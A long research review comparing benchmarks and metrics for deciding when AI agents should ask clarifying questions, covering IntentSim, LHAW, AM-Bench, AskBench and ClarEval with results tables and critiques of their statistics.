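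For example, "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?" could refer to awards won or to nominations. In Zhang and Choi's illustration, 80% of the simulated replies choose awards won and 20% choose nominations, for an entropy of 0.72 bits. For "There, on the trunk", 60% choose the back of a car and 40% choose a storage chest, for an entropy of 0.97 bits. If the system could ask about only one of them, it would ask about the trunk because the entropy is higher.

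The grouping step can hide real ambiguity. Suppose the simulated replies about the sales report are "the first quarter", "the first fiscal quarter" and "the first calendar quarter". Both specific replies imply the vague one, so all three could be put in the same group. The score would then be zero, although the two specific replies contradict each other.

Zhang and Choi compare methods by giving each one an interaction budget. If the budget is 20%, the system asks about the 20% of requests with the highest scores and answers the rest directly. They then calculate the resulting improvement as a share of the improvement from clarifying every request. Choosing requests at random achieves a 20% share on average.

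They also report AUROC. Given one request that a clarifying question would fix and one that it would not, this is the probability that the first gets a higher score. Random scores give 0.5. The table shows the results for GPT-3 on AmbigQA questions. "Answer likelihood" uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer. "Self-Ask" has the model judge whether it needs a follow-up question. "Answer spread" samples several answers and measures how much they differ.

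| Method | AUROC | Gain at 10% budget | Gain at 20% budget | Gain at 30% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.5 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Answer likelihood | 0.590 | 14% | 25% | 35% |
| Self-Ask | 0.538 | 6% | 18% | 32% |
| Answer spread | 0.625 | 17% | 29% | 49% |
| IntentSim | 0.628 | 17% | 29% | 49% |

With a budget of 30%, IntentSim and the simpler answer spread each achieved about half of the possible gain. Zhang and Choi tested six combinations of model and task, including translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. IntentSim had the highest AUROC in four of them, though never above 0.63, and with one of the Llama 2 models it was no better than chance on the questions. GPT-3 and Llama 2 are several generations old, so the ranking of methods may not hold for current models.

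The two measures can also rank methods differently. On translation, Self-Ask had by far the lowest AUROC, 0.371, but matched or beat every other method at each budget. AUROC depends on the whole ranking of requests, while the result at a given budget depends only on which requests are at the top. The budget result matters more for an agent that can ask only a few questions.

A test that gives rare readings of a question the same weight as common ones makes asking look more valuable than it would be for most users. When Zhang and Choi counted every listed reading equally, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy by 18 points, from 23% to 41%. When they used the reading behind the original dataset's answer, as a stand-in for what a real user probably meant, it raised accuracy by 10 points, from 52% to 62%.

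### How later studies have used and challenged the method

Nahum and colleagues agree that readings are a better guide to ambiguity than answers. Different readings can have the same answer. For example, the tallest building in the world is the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. A model that knows about only one reading may also repeat its answer for the others. Conversely, a model may answer two wordings of the same reading differently. Their method has a model list clarified versions of a request, merges those that mean the same thing, and can estimate how likely each one is. Its AUROC averaged 0.633 over three labelled sets, compared with 0.609 for the best answer-based method, and it generated 4 to 26 times less text. The improvement in AUROC is small, and an answer-based method was marginally ahead on AmbigQA with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

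Another problem is that IntentSim takes all its simulated replies from one model, which may keep producing the same interpretation of a request. Yang and colleagues found a similar effect with sampled answers. On IN3, where annotators marked 88% of requests as unclear, sampling repeated answers from a single model flagged only 34%, while sampling one answer from each of five models flagged 73%. But on ClariLM-test, where 62% of requests are labelled unclear, the single model came closer, flagging 54% compared with 78% for the five models.

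Baan and colleagues show the model ten of its own answers to a question, then let it interpret the variation and choose whether to answer, ask for clarification or decline. The accuracy of one model, Qwen3-14B, rose from 40% to about 60%, but mostly because it declined questions it would have got wrong, which do not count towards accuracy. The model could not reliably tell from the variation whether the question was ambiguous or whether it did not know the answer.

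### Does ambiguity depend on the reader?

Ambiguity labels describe only the text, but Tang and colleagues argue that ambiguity also depends on the model reading it. The answer to "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model has to choose between these answers only if it knows both films. Tang and colleagues use "world ambiguity" for the set of all correct answers and "model ambiguity" for the subset that a particular model can produce.

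*Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (2024) uses an earlier version of the idea. It has a model add the missing details to a question itself, and treats the question as ambiguous for that model if this makes the model much more certain of its answer.

Tang and colleagues use a more elaborate test. A model lists possible answers, writes a more specific question for each one, and answers each question ten times. It keeps the answers that come back at least six times. The model should decline to answer if no answers remain, give the answer if one remains, and ask if two or more remain. When they used model ambiguity as the standard, most of the existing methods they tested, including IntentSim, did little better than chance. This matters for IntentSim because a clarifying question only helps if the model can answer the reading that the user confirms.

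The weakness of this approach is that a model can be right not to ask only because it doesn't know enough. Under this rule, a model that knows only the 2016 film should answer "Scarlett Johansson" without asking, and a user who meant the 1967 film gets the wrong name. An agent with a search tool could have found the other film. The readings available to the user therefore seem more important than those the model remembers when judging whether an agent should have asked. Model ambiguity is more useful for explaining why an agent did not ask.

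Background knowledge can also make a clarifying question unnecessary. Toles, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, give the example "Napoleon Bonaparte was 167cm. Who is taller, Shaquille O'Neal or Napoleon Bonaparte?" The text alone is insufficient because it omits O'Neal's height, but anyone who knows that he was a very tall basketball player can answer.

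Toles and colleagues tested how often a missing fact matters. They took trivia questions that require combining several facts from Wikipedia and deleted one from each. A model then asked for the missing information, and a second model replied with one fact from a list that contained the deleted fact, the other relevant facts and an average of 39 irrelevant ones. A third model answered the trivia question with and without the reply. They call this setup PACQ, for pragmatic asking of clarifying questions, because they judge a question by how useful the answer is.

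Only about 28% of the questions with a deleted fact were improvable, meaning that at least one possible reply would have raised the third model's score. In some of the other cases, the model had already memorized the fact, another fact contained the same information, or the model answered correctly by chance. In others, it would have failed even with all the facts. Toles and colleagues chose a small model, Flan-T5-Base, because it was less likely to have memorized the answers. A stronger model would probably have memorized more of the deleted facts.

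They scored the questions by the share of the lost performance that the reply restored:

recovery = 100 × (score with reply − score without) ÷ (score with all facts − score without)

GPT-4o recovered 42%, about half as much as a human who wrote questions for a sample of the tasks. Llama 3 8B recovered 27%, only slightly more than the 22.5% recovered by a program that repeated the trivia question. The program apparently did this well because the second model tended to choose facts that shared words with the question. After training on the questions it had written that retrieved the deleted fact, Llama 3 recovered 37%.

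### Stating an assumption

Instead of asking or silently guessing, an agent can state its assumption and go ahead. For example, it can write at the top of the sales report that "quarter" means the fiscal quarter.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* measures how often agents do this. The researchers compared the first and last versions of each question in the chat logs of three junior researchers who had used a research agent for two weeks. These users most often added the scope (such as a period or population), the precise technical terms, or preferences about the answer. The researchers then removed these details from questions in three benchmarks and gave the edited questions to three agents.

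A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, labeled each response "Ask" if the agent asked a question before or instead of answering in full, "Assume" if it stated at least one assumption and then answered in full, and "Unaware" if it showed no sign of noticing the gap. On a sample of 192 responses, the model's labels agreed closely with human labels (Cohen's kappa was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). However, the researchers had used the same sample to develop the categories, so agreement on new responses might be lower.

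The table gives the results for two of the benchmarks when all three kinds of detail were missing.

| Benchmark | Agent | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 with tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
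| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi DeepResearch | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

Only GPT-5.4 asked clarifying questions with any regularity, and no agent asked in more than 2% of runs when only the scope was missing. An AI judge graded the answers by how well they met the needs expressed in the original, complete question. Scores fell by 26% to 65% when all the details were missing.

An agent labeled "unaware" has not always missed something important. One question was about how methotrexate works in treating moderate-to-severe atopic dermatitis. When the researchers removed "moderate-to-severe", DR Tulu's answer still got a perfect score. When they replaced the name of a fungus, *Duddingtonia flagrans*, with "a fungus" in another question, the score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Labeling both questions underspecified penalizes an agent equally for overlooking either gap.

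Stating an assumption did not seem to help. In three of the four conditions (one for each kind of missing detail and one for all of them together), answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that had not noticed the gap. The researchers suggest that agents may overlook mainly the mild gaps, which are easy to fill correctly, and notice the serious ones. If so, the comparison does not show that stating an assumption makes an answer worse. To test that, they would need the same agent to answer the same question with and without stating one.

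The grading also leaves out the main benefit of a stated assumption, which is that the user can correct it. A manager who reads "fiscal quarter" at the top of a draft can ask for the calendar quarter instead. This works only if the manager sees the draft before the agent sends it to the team.

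## Does the task fail without the answer and succeed with it?

Researchers can also judge whether a fact was needed from the finished work rather than the wording of the request. They compare a run where the agent has full information with two runs where it lacks the fact, one where it can ask for the fact and one where it can't.

Suppose an agent gets the sales report right in 9 of 10 runs when the instructions name the fiscal quarter, in 4 of 10 when they don't, and in 8 of 10 when it may ask. Withholding the quarter cost five successes, and asking won back four of them:

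share recovered = (success with questions − success without) ÷ (success with full information − success without) = (8 − 4) ÷ (9 − 4) = 80%

The denominator measures how much the agent needed the fact, whether or not it asks. The numerator also depends on whether the agent asks, understands the reply and uses it, so an agent can recover nothing even when the fact was necessary.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 500 software problems. GPT-4o rewrote each problem description with less detail, and a simulated user had the original. The prompt required agents to ask questions because they rarely did so otherwise. All six models did better with questions than without, but worse than with the full description. By asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with the full description, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

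Those percentages compare success with questions to success with full information, so they don't show how much of the lost performance the questions recovered. An agent that solves 60% of tasks with full information, 50% with the fact withheld and 54% with questions reaches 90% of its full-information rate but recovers only 40% of what it lost. Agents that guess well can therefore score high even if their questions help little. The full-information run was also not a strict upper limit, because the simulated user could name the files that needed changing, which a full description does not always do.

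### How LHAW finds the facts that matter

HiL-Bench establishes that clarification is necessary before evaluating agents, by keeping only tasks that agents almost never solve without asking. LHAW, Scale AI's benchmark of long tasks, instead removes facts from existing tasks and uses repeated runs to see which removals lower performance.

Pu and colleagues drew their tasks from MCP-Atlas (using tools from many outside services), TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated software firm) and SWE-Bench Pro (code repairs). They kept only tasks that agents could handle with full instructions. For MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro, each of three reference models had to solve the task at least once in three attempts. Models fully completed TheAgentCompany tasks too rarely for that rule, so Pu and colleagues kept the 13 tasks on which models earned at least half of the partial credit.

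The language model splits the instructions into pieces, classifies each piece as a goal, a constraint, an input or context, and scores its criticality and guessability. The name of a file the agent must create scores 0 for guessability because nobody could infer it, while the name of a file the agent must read scores 0.5 because the agent could list the folder's contents. The model also has access to a successful run and the grading criteria, which show whether the agent used each piece.

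The next step is to remove one or two pieces of information. One office task asks for spreadsheet headers in sky blue, with an exact colour code. The researchers can delete the colour, replace it with "a specific shade of blue", or replace it with "an appropriate color". In a trial with over 200 versions of the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30% after deletions and 19% after vague replacements. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "the file" leads agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while a missing detail is easier to notice. The final benchmark uses only deletions, so it may understate how much vague instructions hurt performance.

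The scores are forecasts, and some removals turn out to be harmless. In a payroll task, the researchers deleted the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings. The remaining text still specified a file called april-payroll.xlsx with a column headed "Total Earnings". The agent was expected to ask what calculation to perform, but most readers could work that out.

To find out which removals matter, Pu and colleagues run an agent three times on each shortened task, or variant. They record which of the task's checkpoints each run passes and sort the variants by the results.

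| Label | Successes in three runs | Final results | What the project's code treats as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | None | Differ between runs | Ask |
| Divergent | One or two | Differ between runs | Go ahead |
| Benign | Three | The same | Go ahead |
| New task | None | The same, and they complete a different but valid task | Discard the variant |

"New task" covers cases such as shortening "find all users aged 18 to 34" to "find all users". The shortened request is complete, but an agent that follows it exactly fails the original check.

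Real gaps can also get this label. Suppose all three runs of the sales report use the calendar quarter when the user meant the fiscal one. Because all three fail in the same way, an AI judge has to decide whether they completed the shortened request as written. The judge is instructed to say no if the agent assumed anything, so the result depends on whether it counts using the calendar quarter as an assumption. Shared wrong defaults are among the errors a clarifying question would best prevent, but they are the ones this check is most likely to exclude.

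The advice for divergent variants is also doubtful, because lucky guesses would count as a reason to go ahead. An agent that picks at random between two quarters has a 75% chance of succeeding in one or two of three runs, even though on average half of its reports are wrong.

For TheAgentCompany, the procedure produced 146 outcome-critical variants, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. The researchers then sampled from each group. The released benchmark has 285 variants across all three sources, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. The researchers chose these proportions, so an average over all 285 partly reflects that choice.

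### Why three runs are not enough

An agent that solves a variant 30% of the time has a 34% chance (0.7³) of failing three times in a row. About a third of such variants would therefore look outcome-critical. It would take nine runs to bring that chance below 5%.

Task selection has the same weakness. If an agent solves a task 30% of the time whether or not it has the fact, it has a 66% chance of at least one success in three full-information runs and a 34% chance of failing all three runs without the fact. The fact therefore has a 23% chance of looking necessary although it makes no difference. Requiring success from several models lowers this risk, but testing hundreds of variants gives the error many chances to occur.

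Chance also affects scores on whole benchmarks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at the 500 software problems in SWE-Bench Verified. Scores from a single run of the whole set varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers picked. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that detecting a two-point gain on the same set takes about nine runs, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36. A set of 100 variants has a fifth as many tasks, so it would need roughly five times as many runs for the same precision.

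LHAW's results on SWE-Bench Pro illustrate the problem. Without asking questions, GPT-5.2 solved 0% of the outcome-critical variants and 100% of the divergent and benign ones. The definitions guarantee these rates if the labels came from GPT-5.2's own runs. On the same outcome-critical variants, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% without asking, Gemini 3 Flash 39% and Gemini 3 Pro 26%. These models may have inferred facts that GPT-5.2 could not, or GPT-5.2 may have been unlucky. Either way, a variant is outcome-critical only relative to a particular agent.

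When GPT-5.2 could ask questions, it solved 22 of these 31 variants (71%), which accounts for its entire gain on the 100 SWE-Bench Pro variants. But if those variants were put in the group because GPT-5.2 had failed them, it would probably have solved some on a second try without asking anything. Measuring the gain fairly would require new runs without questions after the variants were sorted.

### What asking won back

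The table gives pass@3 for each model and set of tasks. The gain per question is the increase in pass@3, in percentage points, divided by the number of questions asked.

| Tasks | Model | Full information | Fact withheld, no questions | Fact withheld, questions allowed | Ask rate | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
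| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | 32% | 39% | 48% | 0.08 |
| TheAgentCompany | Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 32% | 37% | 18% | 0.24 |
| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.2 | 62% | 34% | 40% | 87% | 0.04 |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 29% | 35% | 79% | 0.04 |
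| TheAgentCompany | Gemini 3 Flash | 69% | 32% | 36% | 32% | 0.10 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% | 0.06 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% | 0.08 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% | 0.00 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% | 0.00 |

The evidence is clearest on MCP-Atlas, where each variant comes from a different task. Averaged over the five models, asking raised pass@3 from 10% to 63% on outcome-critical variants and from 65% to 73% on divergent ones, but left it at 94% on benign ones. So asking helped mostly where the earlier runs had shown the fact was needed. Even so, the models together recovered only a little over half of what they had lost.

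On TheAgentCompany, the gains are four to seven points, or about four to six of the 85 variants. Gemini 3 Flash's results on SWE-Bench Pro suggest how much of that could be noise. It asked no questions there, yet its partial-credit score was seven points higher in the runs where it could have asked. That difference is nearly as large as the largest partial-credit gain on TheAgentCompany, which was eight points.

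The instructions may explain part of this, because when agents could ask, their prompt warned them that a program would check for exact answers and that the task might lack critical information. That warning could make an agent work more carefully even if it never asks. It also makes the ask rates higher than they would be with a user who doesn't know that anything is missing. Giving agents the full instructions along with the warning and the question tool would show how much of the asking the warning causes.

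The ask rates also need some care, because Pu and colleagues report two different figures for Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas. They define the ask rate as the share of runs with a question, which would be 56% (167 of 300 runs), but their table gives 73%. The higher figure may be the share of variants on which the model asked in at least one of three runs.

GPT-5.2 asked the most questions on every set of tasks. On MCP-Atlas it asked roughly 480 and reached 74%, while Gemini 3 Pro asked about 160 and reached 72%. But asking often seems to have helped on SWE-Bench Pro, where GPT-5.2 had the highest pass rate and the highest gain per question. The sorting problem probably inflates both figures.

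### What gain per question divides by

Sonnet 4.5 gained 32 points on MCP-Atlas and asked 186 questions over all 300 runs, so its gain per question is 32 ÷ 186 = 0.17. This figure depends on the number of tasks, because the total number of questions grows as tasks are added and the gain in points doesn't. With another 100 similar variants, the gain would still be about 32 points, but Sonnet would ask about 372 questions and its gain per question would halve to 0.09. Running each variant more often would also increase the number of questions.

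Scores on this measure are therefore comparable between models only when the tasks and the number of runs are the same. Gemini 3 Pro's 0.24 on TheAgentCompany's 85 variants isn't comparable with Sonnet's 0.17 on 100 MCP-Atlas variants. The figures for TheAgentCompany are also about twice what the formula gives for the published ask rates.

Dividing the number of additional successful runs by the number of questions would fix the scaling problem. If an agent succeeded in 90 of 300 runs without asking questions and in 180 of 300 when it asked 186 questions, it would gain 0.48 successful runs per question. Doubling the set of tasks would double both the additional successes and the questions, so the result would stay the same.

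Even on a properly scaled measure, agents would score well by asking only when the benefit is most obvious. Gemini 3 Pro has the best gain per question in the table, but on TheAgentCompany it solved only about four more variants by asking. It asked nothing on most of the others and failed many of them.

### A supervisor and a busy executive

Pu and colleagues also tested whether an agent asks less when it believes interruptions are disruptive. They ran Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas with one of three notes added to its instructions. In the first, a supervisor is in a live session with the agent, waiting to answer. In the second, a standard user is busy with other work but available. In the third, an executive should not be disturbed unless going ahead would lead to a factual error.

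| Note | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in partial credit | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 266 | +25.6 points | 0.09 |
| Standard user | 241 | +23.8 points | 0.10 |
| No note | 186 | +23.3 points | 0.13 |
| Busy executive | 124 | +16.7 points | 0.13 |

The agent responded sensibly. It asked about 0.99 questions per run on outcome-critical variants when it thought it had a supervisor, and 0.22 on benign variants when it thought it had an executive. Going from the executive to no note added 62 questions and 6.6 points, while going from no note to the supervisor added 80 questions and only 2.3 points. The extra questions for the supervisor were therefore worth little. The averages in the last column, 0.13 and 0.09, partly hide this because they include all the questions.

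The simulated user was never busy or annoyed. The test shows that the agent adjusts to what it has read about the user, but not whether 124 questions would suit a real executive.

### What the failure labels add

An AI judge checked the MCP-Atlas runs that contained questions for seven faults: wording a question badly, asking about the wrong gap, asking too much, asking too little, asking at a bad time, misreading the answer, and failing to use it. The judge marked poor wording in 97% of GPT-5.2's runs and 45% of Gemini 3 Flash's. It marked asking too much in 38% of GPT-5.2's runs and 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's.

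Most of the wording faults came from combining several questions into one. Whether that is a fault is partly a matter of taste, and combining questions may not have hurt the agents much, because the simulated user on MCP-Atlas had instructions to answer whatever parts of a combined question it could.

In the results from Pu and colleagues, missing the critical gap seems to matter more than phrasing a question clumsily. For Claude Opus 4.5, the judge marked poor wording in 63% of all runs with questions and in 62% of those that failed. Questions about the wrong gap appeared in 39% of all runs with questions but 68% of the failed ones, and too few questions in 25% and 54%. This supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the quality of questions is a main reason agents fail to recover. Even the narrower claim rests only on a correlation, since variants with more missing information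 are harder and also leave more gaps to overlook.

### Estimating the gain without a simulated user

For AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues adapted 48 tasks and wrote seven versions of each. One version is complete. In each of the other six, the goal, the context or a constraint is ambiguous or missing. They ran every version three times with each combination of five models and four harnesses, for 20,160 runs. A run succeeds only if the agent finishes the work and obeys the constraints in the complete version.

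Nobody answers the agents' questions, so the researchers estimate what each run would have achieved with an answer:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

C is 1 if the agent asked a question in that run and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise. F is the success rate of the same model in the same harness over three runs of the complete version. A run in which the agent asked a question is therefore scored F, and any other run keeps its observed result.

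If an agent succeeds in two of its three complete runs, F is 0.67. The score for a run in which it asked and then failed rises from 0 to 0.67, but the score falls from 1 to 0.67 if it asked, got no reply and succeeded anyway. The estimate can therefore fall when an agent asks, as it did for two pairings of GLM-5.3 with a harness when the context was ambiguous.

The table shows averages over all 20 combinations of model and harness.

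| What the request lacks | Finished the work | Obeyed the restrictions | Succeeded | Ask rate | Estimated success | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – | – |
| Clear goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% | +6.6 |
| Any goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% | +24.1 |
| Clear context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% | +6.6 |
| Needed context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% | +9.6 |
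| Clear constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% | +3.1 |
| Stated constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% | +3.2 |

The gain is largest when the goal is missing. An agent given only the input file's location can do little except ask or make up a task. Agents asked in 31.8% of these runs, and the formula raised the success rate of those runs by about 76 points, for an overall gain of about 24 points.

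When the instructions left out constraints, agents finished the work as often as they did with complete instructions, but never within those constraints. The estimated gain in success is only 3.2 points because the agents rarely asked clarifying questions. For the few runs where they did ask, the gain calculated with the formula is 65 points. A small gain therefore doesn't mean the answers would have been useless.

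It may not be fair to blame the agents for this. In one scheduling task, the complete instructions ban the agent from opening protected profiles and validation files. The version without this ban tells the agent to use any validation material that looks useful. An agent that follows this instruction fails, and has no obvious reason to ask first.

The estimate assumes that the reply is complete and that the agent then works as well as it would have with complete instructions. In the experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, agents that asked reached only 54% to 89% of their full-information rates. If answered runs in AM-Bench reached 80% of F, the gain for missing goals would shrink from 24 points to about 19, and at 54% it would be about 12. Either gain would still be larger than those for the other kinds of gap. The formula also ignores anything the agent did before it asked, including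 opening a forbidden file, so it probably overstates the small gains for constraints.

The estimate does not depend on how a particular simulated user behaves, so agents are easier to compare. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents asked questions in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness, compared with 10.7% in Codex, 9.5% in NanoBot and 8.5% in OpenClaw. Without NullClaw, the models differ more than the harnesses do.

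The harness affects models differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of its runs in NullClaw and 3% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 11% in NullClaw and 19% in OpenClaw. Codex had a higher observed success rate than NullClaw (22% vs. 20%) but a lower estimated one (30% vs. 36%). NullClaw's lead in the estimate comes entirely from runs in which the agent asked and nobody answered, so it depends on the assumption about replies.

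### When the answer arrives

An answer that arrives when the agent has done half the work may help less than the same answer at the start. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this on 84 of LHAW's variants with up to four models. They counted how many actions each agent typically needed with full information. They then removed the question tool and sent the agent the missing fact after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number, in a message beginning with words such as "By the way". This measures the value of the answer separately from the agent's ability to ask for it. The table shows pass@3 when the missing fact was a goal or an input, such as the data source.

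| Tasks | Missing fact | From the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| MCP-Atlas | Input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a task helped almost as much as learning it at the start, but learning it at 70% or later helped very little. In one example, the user wants a CSV file and the agents assume JSON. By the middle of the task, two of the three models have built their work around JSON and have to throw away several steps.

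Gulati and colleagues say that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer at all. Their SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this, since agents did better with even the latest answers about goals and inputs than with none. The best support for the claim is the drop from 33% to 25% for inputs on MCP-Atlas, which amounts to about two of 28 model-variant pairs. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found a significant benefit only for outcome-critical variants with missing goals or constraints, and only when the answer came no later than 30% of the way through.

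They also let three models ask freely in 100 TheAgentCompany sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Agents that ask this late would do worse than AM-Bench estimates if their tasks behaved like those in MCP-Atlas. The estimate for missing goals is probably more reliable than the others, because an agent with no goal can't get far before it has to ask. In one AM-Bench run, the agent only listed its tools and read a policy file before asking what it was supposed to produce.

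## Could the agent have found the answer itself?

Comparing runs with and without a fact shows whether the work depends on it, but not whether the user had to supply it. For example, the sales report depends on the sales data, but the agent can find that data in the project folder.

An answer may already be available in three places, and each requires a different check.

| Where the answer already is | Redundant question about the sales report | What a scorer has to know |
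|---|---|---|
| The request or the conversation so far | Should I send the report to anyone? | What the user and the agent have written |
| Files, records or tools the agent can inspect | Where are the sales data? | Everything the agent could have opened, and how much work that would have taken |
| Common knowledge or an obvious default | Should the totals cover all three months? | What almost any user would expect |

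### What the user has already said

Zhao and colleagues measure this kind of redundancy in AskBench, a set of 800 test conversations based on exam-style questions in mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. A language model removes or blurs details in half of the test cases and adds confident false claims to the other half. In both halves, it lists what it changed.

After each message from the model under test, an AI judge reads the conversation, the original question, the correct answer and the list, and reports which items are unresolved. A missing detail counts as resolved only when the user has stated or confirmed it, even if the model inferred it correctly. A false claim counts as resolved when the model has corrected it. If the message is a question, a simulated user answers only what the model asked. The model normally gets three turns and must answer on the last.

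Coverage is the share of answered cases in which the model resolved every item before answering. The redundant-question rate is the share of cases in which the model asked at least one more question after every item was resolved. The table also gives the share of correct final answers. Zhao and colleagues trained the last two models from Qwen2.5-7B, one on missing details and the other on false claims.

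| Model | Missing details: correct | Coverage | Redundant | False claims: correct | Coverage | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0.0% | 84.0% | 74.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 73.0% | 60.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% | 44.3% | 18.8% | 0.8% |
| Trained on missing details | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% | 62.8% | 64.1% | 21.0% |
| Trained on false claims | 61.7% | 80.7% | 14.1% | 54.8% | 89.4% | 46.3% |

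Gemini's rate of zero redundant questions on missing details is weak evidence of restraint, because the model resolved the whole list in only about 12% of cases and so rarely had the chance to ask one. The turn limit also lowers the rate for every model. A model that obeys the limit can ask only in its first two messages, so a question can count as redundant only if the first message resolved the whole list. In a sample of 50 cases with missing details, the lists averaged 3.7 items.

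Of the two trained models, the one trained on false claims had 13 points more coverage on missing details and asked redundant questions almost five times as often, but the two models gave correct answers equally often.

The measure misses some redundant questions. If the user says "fiscal" and the agent asks again which quarter they mean before asking about the team, the repeated question doesn't count as redundant because the team was still unknown when the agent asked it.

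The lists also contain details that a model may not need. Gemini answered 57% of the cases correctly but obtained every listed detail in only 12%, so more than three-quarters of its correct answers came without the full list. In those cases it may have guessed, remembered the exam question, or worked out the answer from the remaining information. Zhao and colleagues' quality check found that some removed details were not strictly decisive, yet asking about one of them would count as filling a gap.

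Finally, the rate depends on how the judge scores the middle of a conversation, where judges agree least. When three AI judges scored the same 50 conversations, each pair agreed on 96% to 98% of the final answers, but on only 60% to 80% of the checklists for earlier turns.

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, approach redundancy through the number of turns an agent needs. They took 750 programming problems and made three unclear versions of each by removing the goal, removing technical details, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. A simulated user answers from a fixed script. Three measures describe the conversation:

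- Key question coverage is the share of the user's main intentions that the agent's questions touch. It catches an agent that asks about details and misses the purpose.
- Missing premises recall is the share of the missing technical details, such as the order in which to sort a list, that the agent has cleared up by the end. It catches an agent that starts work too early.
- Average turns to clarify is the average number of the turn on which each of those details was cleared up. It catches an agent that takes a long time to reach the point.

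Suppose the agent asks about the quarter on its first turn and the team on its second, for an average of 1.5 turns. If it asks where the data are in between, the team question moves to the third turn and the average rises to 2. If it asks about the data last, the average stays at 1.5. AskBench would count the redundant data question only when it comes last, so the two benchmarks detect redundant questions at different points in a conversation.

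| Agent | Key question coverage | Missing premises recall | Average turns to clarify | Efficiency-adjusted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 52.9% | 95.1% | 1.49 | 0.722 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 75.4% | 93.0% | 1.90 | 0.605 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 66.8% | 64.0% | 1.65 | 0.456 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 54.4% | 64.3% | 2.40 | 0.365 |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 37.6% | 39.6% | 1.58 | 0.290 |

The average covers only the details the agent cleared up, so an agent that gives up early can look efficient. Aider needed about as few turns as GPT5-Coder but recovered less than half as much. Efficiency-adjusted recall corrects for this by scoring each missing detail 1 ÷ log₂(turn + 1), based on the turn when the agent clears it up. The score is 1 on the first turn, 0.63 on the second and 0.5 on the third. A detail the agent never clears up scores 0.

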